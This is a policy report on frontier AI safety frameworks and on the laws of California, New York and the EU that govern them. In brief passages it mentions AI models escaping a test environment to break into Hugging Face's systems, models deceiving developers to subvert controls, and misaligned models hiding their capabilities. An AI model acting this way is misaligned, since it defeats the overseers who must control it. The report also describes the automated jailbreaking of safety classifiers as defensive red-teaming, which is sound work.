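Google's framework now includes a useful list of changes. The list for version 3.1 covers additions such as the TCLs, but omits that Google replaced its promise to update the framework every year with a promise to review it every year. For earlier versions, it gives only dates. Readers still have to compare the documents line by line to find out what Google has withdrawn.

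The study's ranking has several limits. It graded documents, so a careful company that publishes little scores badly, while a company that ignores its own framework can score well. The study cites xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share evaluation results. It also graded whether a promise existed, not whether it was good, so a company could earn points for a threshold set far too high. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 policy and Google's version 3.1.

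The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a newer grading that uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its seven expert reviewers gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. The institute drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so the two gradings are not fully independent, but the reviewers did their own scoring. They too found that companies rarely set numerical thresholds. Most other safeguards depend on protecting model weights, but the institute could not assess how much companies invest in this because they rarely disclose it.

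Employees can see much of what outsiders can't, but they need a safe way to report it. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90% on this point. The company lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, and promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Most frameworks offered little or nothing comparable. According to the Future of Life Institute, only two of nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy by mid-2026.

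### Results with and without safeguards

A promise about safeguards is of little use without test results. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should report both what a version of the model that refuses nothing can do and how often the safeguarded version helps with dangerous requests.

One result without the other can mislead. Suppose two models each comply with 5% of harmful requests. With their safeguards removed, the first answers 80% of such requests correctly and the second 10%. The refusal rates are identical, but a thief who steals the weights gains eight times as many useful answers from the first model. Bowen and colleagues draw different conclusions from each combination of results:

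| | Safeguarded model reliably refuses | Safeguarded model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found without safeguards** | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release, but a more capable successor will need better safeguards |
| **Dangerous capability found without safeguards** | May be safe as a restricted service, if the weights are secure | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

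The company reports they reviewed rarely included both kinds of result. Google had tested only the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities. It reported that the model refused more often than earlier ones but gave no rate. Customers could also fine-tune the model on any data, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Anthropic reported on "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but not on how well the safeguards worked. Meta published one sentence on weapons risks for Llama 3.1, without saying which version it had tested. DeepSeek and Alibaba reported neither kind. OpenAI did best, with detailed results of both kinds for o1.

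Bowen and colleagues then ran a small test in which they sent four models 39 dangerous questions about chemistry. GPT-4o complied with about half, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10–15%, or about four to six questions each. On a measure of chemical knowledge, GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75%, well above the other two. If 60% were the highest acceptable score, GPT-4o would need better safeguards before any release, whereas OpenAI could offer o1 through a restricted service. The capability scores alone would not have distinguished GPT-4o from o1. With so few questions, the test is only an illustration, and Bowen and colleagues present it as one.

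One objection is that a safety case needs only one sound argument, so if a model cannot do anything dangerous, there is no need to test its refusals. Bowen and colleagues answer that the developer will probably rely on the same safeguards for the next model, which may be dangerous. This is persuasive for a quick refusal test, but less so for thousands of hours of red-teaming. They concede that a version of the model without refusals is a security risk, since someone could steal it, and that their proposal does little about a misaligned model that hides what it can do.

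In its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the Future of Life Institute similarly advised Google DeepMind to publish results for models without safety guardrails. Reporting has improved since then, most of all in OpenAI's system card for Astra. But Google reported a good deal about the capabilities of Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro and almost nothing about how often their safeguards failed.

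### What Google would tell governments

Under its framework, Google aims to inform the appropriate government authorities if it judges that a model at a Critical Capability Level (CCL) poses a material and "unmitigated" danger to the public, where this would make frontier AI safer. The information may include evaluation results and mitigation plans, subject to confidentiality.

Google only "aims" to do this, and it decides which authorities are appropriate. The word "unmitigated" limits the clause most, because it excludes models that reach a CCL but have safeguards Google considers adequate. The public depends most on the mitigation plan in those cases. Google's rules already forbid releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, so the clause mainly covers models still inside the company and safeguards that fail after release. It would not clearly have applied to the Gemini alerts,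 because Google never concluded that any of those models had reached a CCL.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a better trigger. Stelling and colleagues quote its promise to notify a US government body if a model needed protections stronger than ASL-2, the standard for its less dangerous models. The government would then learn about the capability while the safeguards still worked, and have time to test them. In practice, Google publishes more than its clause requires, and new laws add their own duties, but a company can stop a voluntary practice at any time.

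The GovAI review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework's limited external accountability because Google doesn't specify when it would involve outside experts, what role they would play or what information they would receive. The review suggests that Google could commit to seeking outside input at defined points and publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, as Anthropic does.

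### A safety report that came after the model

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how a promise to publish can fail when it has no date. Google made an experimental version free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025 without publishing any information about safety testing, according to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. PauseAI is a campaign group, but journalists also reported that the information was missing.

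*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists the promises Google appeared to break by not publishing the report. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report on every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art, including its safety evaluations and adversarial testing results. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at the Seoul summit in 2024.

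Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the company regarded the release as "experimental". Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and promised in it that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that a governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Google did not disclose the cyber alert until June, twelve weeks after the public first got access to the model.

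In August, Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) quoted Google's reply that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. In April, Google had not answered when Nolan and Kahn asked about the testing.

As Nolan and Kahn describe them, none of the promises set a deadline or specified whether an experimental version counted as a release. Google could therefore call its report "forthcoming" and maintain that it had kept its promises. A promise to publish the model card on the first day anyone outside the company could use the model would have settled the argument immediately. Google could also have kept that promise easily if, as it said, it had finished its tests before the release.

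### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) lists goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, each with a target date. For several goals, Anthropic has also stated how confident it is of success. It records every change on the same page and keeps the old wording in an archive, *Previous goals* (2026).

For example, in February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. By 1 January 2027, the method had to match or exceed what all the participants in its bug bounty could find together. Because this was a research problem, Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed.

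It completed the goal on 6 October 2026. Its automated system attacked three generations of classifiers with the same eight questions that Anthropic had given to bounty hunters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of classifier and question, and tied in the other. It took one or two days, whereas the bounties had taken weeks or months.

This is a strong result, and readers can use the archive to check it against the original goal. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic describes a comparison only for its biological classifiers. Anthropic also decided for itself that it had passed. It plans to publish a fuller account, which outsiders will need in order to judge the jailbreaks for themselves.

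The record is more informative about the goals that went less well. On 5 May 2026, Anthropic moved its deadline for planning an extremely secure research environment from 15 May to 30 September, to work on broader security improvements first. In October, it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the goal, but acknowledged that it had not focused on the physical security controls. It also retired a goal on making its models follow Claude's Constitution, the document that describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. It did so 18 days after the target date, and acknowledged that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended.

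Readers can use the archive to spot a weakened promise even when Anthropic describes the change neutrally. Anthropic originally planned to update the public Constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal change. In July, it "clarified" that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. If that model takes six months to reach deployment, the public may now wait nine months instead of three. There may be good reasons for this, but it is more than a clarification.

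In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic's roadmap contains "public goals" rather than commitments. This is true, and Anthropic can drop a goal without violating its policy. The roadmap makes delays and retreats visible but doesn't prevent them.

Anthropic uses its risk reports to assess how much catastrophic risk remains from its systems, given what they can do and how it protects them. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a report and approve the reviewers. Blockchain News reported that these reviewers get "unredacted or minimally-redacted access" and criticise the company's reasoning in public.

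### What should stay secret?

Publication can help attackers, and a concrete plan can help them more than a vague one. A thief who reads a promise to reach SL3 by 31 March learns that the weights will be easier to steal before then. Someone planning a poisoning can learn from a list of 200 harmful requests which questions experts consider important. The pass mark is much less useful to an attacker, who can learn how strong the safeguards are by trying to get past them.

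Redaction solves most of this problem if someone independent can see what was removed. Anthropic removes sensitive details from its public roadmap but gives the full version to all full-time employees, the board and the Trust, so hundreds of people can notice if a redaction hides an embarrassment instead of a vulnerability. But they all work for the company or help to govern it, and outsiders have to rely on one of them to speak up.

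Companies also worry about trade secrets. Under the Seoul commitments, they may withhold information if publishing it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", though they should still share the details with their own governments. Each company judges for itself whether this exception applies. Protecting trade secrets is a fair reason to withhold training methods or the scores of an unannounced model, but publishing a pass mark, a deadline or the name of the person who decides is unlikely to help a rival develop its own models.

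For information that really is dangerous, confidential outside review seems the best option. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies give their full methods and results to government AI safety institutes, which would then write public summaries. This works only if the reviewers can publish unfavorable findings. All twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Payment can also compromise a review, and the Future of Life Institute notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers.

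Delaying publication makes sense for weaknesses that the developer can repair. The developer can publish a jailbreak once the fix works, and other developers can then check their own models. The delay needs an end date, or the report may never be published. The conditions for releasing a model should be published before the release, because otherwise people will already be using the model by the time outsiders can object.

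The worry that publication leads to modest promises is harder to answer. If critics and courts punish missed targets, lawyers will advise companies to set easy ones. Stelling and colleagues found that companies outside the five leading developers had the highest score on 16 of their 65 criteria. One explanation they offer is that these companies face less pressure to carry out what they write. They also mention the argument that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. Staff who run the tests have a reason to avoid a finding that would force an expensive pause.

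Public grading has the opposite effect, since a company that wants to hire safety researchers does not want to come last. Stating confidence in each goal, as Anthropic does, also makes ambitious goals less risky for a company's reputation. A developer that sets ten independent goals and gives each a 70% chance of success should expect to miss three. The chance of meeting all ten is about 3%, so a perfect record would suggest that the goals were too easy. Probabilistic goals work for research and construction, where nobody can guarantee a date, but they should not replace firm conditions for release. A developer can say that it has a 70% chance of finishing a safeguard by June and still promise not to release the model without it.

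## What do laws require developers to write, publish and follow?

A condition for release is harder to drop if a government can punish the developer for ignoring it. California gained that power in January 2026, when its law SB 53 took effect. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union goes further than California by making developers justify their safeguards to a regulator.

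### California: keep to what you wrote

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A computing threshold is simple, but it misses models that reach the same abilities with less computing. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

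A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, of which these are closest to a mitigation plan:

- setting and testing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying mitigations based on the results
- reviewing whether the mitigations are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
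- using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations
- protecting unreleased weights from theft and tampering
- managing the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

SB 53 does not require a particular level of safety for any of these, such as a minimum security level or refusal rate, and it gives no official the power to reject a framework because its safeguards are too weak. Google's rule that the added likelihood of harm must fall to "an acceptable level" would probably count as a description of its approach, and so would a promise to hold back a model until twenty testers have failed to find a universal jailbreak.

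The second promise is much easier for the state's attorney general to enforce because a breach is easier to prove. SB 53 therefore exposes developers to more legal risk if they write precise promises. This gives them a reason to write vague ones, even though the law is meant to increase transparency.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A model that earns $3 billion a year brings in $1 million about every three hours. The bad publicity from a lawsuit and the internal documents it made public would probably hurt a large company more than the fine.

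A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The wording seems to allow a developer to raise its limit on successful harmful requests from 5% to 10% on 20 April, release the model on 21 April, and publish the change and its justification on 20 May. Outsiders would then learn of the weaker limit only after people were using the model.

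The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the law further. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evade the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a criminal directs with the model's help does not clearly fit any of these. But Google's cyber threshold measures help for human attackers, and all four Gemini alerts included that threshold. California might therefore be unable to fine a developer for breaking a promise about this danger.

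The definition treats marginal risk more strictly than some companies' policies do. It excludes information that people can already find in much the same form, but only if the source is something other than an AI model of this general kind. A developer therefore cannot claim the exclusion by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions for a weapon.

### What California developers must report

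Under SB 53, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It must do so by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and it can use a model card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card 22 days later, which would probably have broken this rule had it applied then. SB 53 exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, but that exemption probably wouldn't cover a release open to everyone.

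In its summaries, a developer does not have to report results both with and without safeguards, and it may redact trade secrets and details that would weaken security if published. It must describe and justify each kind of redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Such an incident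 can fall outside the law because, under its definition, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Without physical harm, an incident counts only if it causes catastrophic damage, or if the model deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers or violations, if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company could not legally retaliate against such an employee for reporting a broken promise to the attorney general. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. Other employees still have California's general whistleblower protections.

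An earlier draft of California's AI safety law would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. Because the audits would have tested only that, a developer with weak protocols could have passed every year. The final law has no such audits. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry.

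### Europe: show that the risk is acceptable

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, which include severe risks to public health and safety. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that refuse must still meet the Act's requirements. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office expects companies that have not signed to comply with the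 Code's chapters in another way.

Under the Safety and Security chapter, a developer must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It looks for other systemic risks as well. The decision about a model then proceeds as follows:

1. For each of the four dangers, the developer defines measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It describes in broad terms the safeguards each tier will require and estimates when it will reach the next one.
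2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this method is sound. It leaves a safety margin for weak tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail.
3. It puts safeguards in place. These may include filtered training data, refusal training, monitoring and staged access. For security, it names the kinds of attackers it intends to withstand.
4. It proceeds with development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must first bring them down. It may have to add safeguards and reassess the model, restrict or withhold the release, or recall a model that people already use.

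METR based much of its fuller template on this procedure. The fourth step is firmer than Google's own framework, where Google has not mentioned putting work on hold since version 3.0. As a signatory, Google has therefore agreed to a clearer stopping rule in Europe than the one in its own framework.

Under the Code, the developer still chooses its tiers and its criteria for accepting risk, with no numerical limit on harm. But it has to defend those choices to the AI Office, which receives the framework and, normally by the time a model goes on sale, a model report. The report has to explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It also describes the evaluations, the safeguards and the role of outside evaluators. The AI Office can then object that a tier is too high or a safeguard too weak, which no official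 can do under SB 53.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive material. For example, the AI Office should have received Google's reasons for accepting Gemini 3 Pro's cyber risk, but the public learned mainly that the safeguards "substantially reduce" it. California's rules partly make up for this, since people in Europe can also read what California requires companies to publish.

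### Enforcement in Europe

The European rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026. According to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), this made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

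The AI Office can also demand documents and order a developer to correct a problem (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It has opened separate channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers, and companies that build on other developers' models. 高 also reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, objected that the EU had learned about the intrusion at Hugging Face from a company blog post. He wants the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

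The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler. Supervision is at an early stage, and requests for documents are little evidence of how the office will judge a safeguard it considers weak. Its capacity is also small. The evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

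### New York's RAISE Act

New York will enforce a weaker law than the one it first enacted. The December 2025 version, summarised in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, would have prohibited deployments that posed a risk of critical harm. Its replacement, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of SB 53 and lets the developer decide whether to deploy.

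New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while SB 53 requires only a description of the developer's approach. A New York regulator could cite the phrase "in detail" to object to a framework that promises "acceptable" risk without explaining the term. New York also requires faster incident reports than SB 53, within 72 hours.

EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new state office began registering large developers on 10 November and that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027 and help pay for the oversight.

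| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU's AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Main duty for the framework | Describe an approach and follow it | Describe it in detail and follow it | Justify why the risk is acceptable |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
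| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can a regulator restrict a release? | No | No | Yes |

### One document or two?

In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet SB 53 and the European Code. It covers the same four dangers as the Code, along with security, incident response and outside expertise. OpenAI kept the internal practices that go beyond legal requirements in a separate document, its Preparedness Framework. Google still uses a single document, its Frontier Safety Framework.

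Because OpenAI has two frameworks, it is unclear which of its promises California can enforce. SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", which it defines as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. The Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition. But OpenAI could argue that it adopted the Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and that the older Preparedness Framework is voluntary. If a court agreed, the penalty would not apply to promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework. This would matter most for promises like OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical threshold.

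The ban on misleading statements would still apply to both documents, because it covers any material statement a developer makes about managing catastrophic risk. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that sincerely promised to stop and changed its mind a year later would probably not have broken it.

Still, there is a good argument for having two documents. If every extra promise carries a legal risk, a company with only one document has a reason to delete whatever the law does not require. Google may have done this when it replaced its promise to update its framework every year with a promise to review it every year. SB 53 requires a yearly review and updates "as appropriate", so the new promise matches the legal minimum. Google has not given this as its reason, and the match could be a coincidence.

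A voluntary document is useful when it preserves promises a company would otherwise drop, but it does harm if the company uses it for promises it would rather not have enforced. OpenAI could settle most of the doubt about its Preparedness Framework by listing which parts it accepts as binding under SB 53. It could also announce changes to the other parts as promptly as SB 53 requires for changes to a legally required framework.

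### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace think tank, defends California's SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma. Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards while producing evidence that legislators can use to write better rules. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a "critical first step" and want others to follow.

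Their study is mainly a guide to implementing the law. They identify several choices that will shape the law for years, including which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They conclude that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. After finishing their work on the study, one writer joined Anthropic, one adviser joined OpenAI, and another writer joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

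SB 53 gives California officials little power to verify what developers report. They receive summaries and incident reports, but the law gives them no right to test a model or demand the full results of a red-team exercise. The public will not learn much from the state's annual reports either, the first of which is due by January 2027, because officials must anonymise and aggregate the incidents.

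Other states have followed California, including Illinois, which has enacted a similar law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, but also notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could replace its duties with weaker or stronger ones.

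### Who else could judge the plan?

Some of the companies that write these plans now want outsiders to judge them. In November 2026, Amodei proposed federal legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over how fast frontier AI advances. Under the proposal, the government could block dangerous training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Embedded evaluators would have access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic has already begun working with some voluntarily.

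Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing before the release of the most advanced models. Independent evaluators would assess other models, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. This would separate the people who test the safeguards from those who profit from the release, although industry would help design the tests. Microsoft also wants legislators to give governments graduated powers in advance. A government could first require more information, tests or safeguards and then, if necessary, restrict a developer's access to computing power.

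California may act sooner. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that state lawmakers want to place independent safety auditors inside the leading companies. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports two bills introduced on 7 December. He thinks AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. SB 27, which is more aggressive, would limit the share of computing power that developers devote to AI research and development, require minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. Mowshowitz expects good objections to its key provisions, and would not have supported such a bill a year earlier for fear that it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively.

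One objection to all of these proposals is that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) therefore argues for starting with mandatory transparency. The objection is strong against a law that prescribes particular classifiers or security tools, which could be out of date within a year, but weaker against having a regulator review the developer's own plan, because the developer can propose whatever safeguards work best at the time.

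A lack of staff may be the larger problem. Suppose a regulator wanted to repeat the 2,000-hour red-team test from the Heron 2 plan. If each employee works 1,600 hours a year, a staff of 36 could run about 29 such tests a year if they did nothing else. Ten new models with four dangers each would need 40 tests. Checking the developer's tests and repeating only the most important ones would take far less time, but it would require access to the full results and staff who can spot a bad test. A rushed approval could be worse than none, since customers might mistake it for proof that the model is safe.

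A regulator can also be too cautious, because the public will blame it for a disaster it allowed, but few people will notice if delaying a model makes a medicine or a software repair arrive three months late. Legislators could reduce this problem by setting a deadline for the decision and requiring the regulator to explain it in writing. They would also need to decide whether the developer may release the model if the regulator misses the deadline. For a model that might be at a critical level, the safer default is to wait.

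Companies' motives also deserve scrutiny, because Anthropic and Microsoft would benefit from rules that match what they already do, and both can afford testing that would strain a smaller competitor. Limiting mandatory government tests to the most advanced models, as Microsoft suggests, would exempt most small developers. Legislators could also bar companies from choosing or paying their own evaluators, and let evaluators publish unfavourable findings without permission.

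A test before release comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment, and a model that helps with AI research can do harm without ever being released. Embedded evaluators could examine such a model while staff are still training it. But Amodei's evaluators would need a way to get a dangerous training run stopped, for example by reporting directly to a government that can block it.
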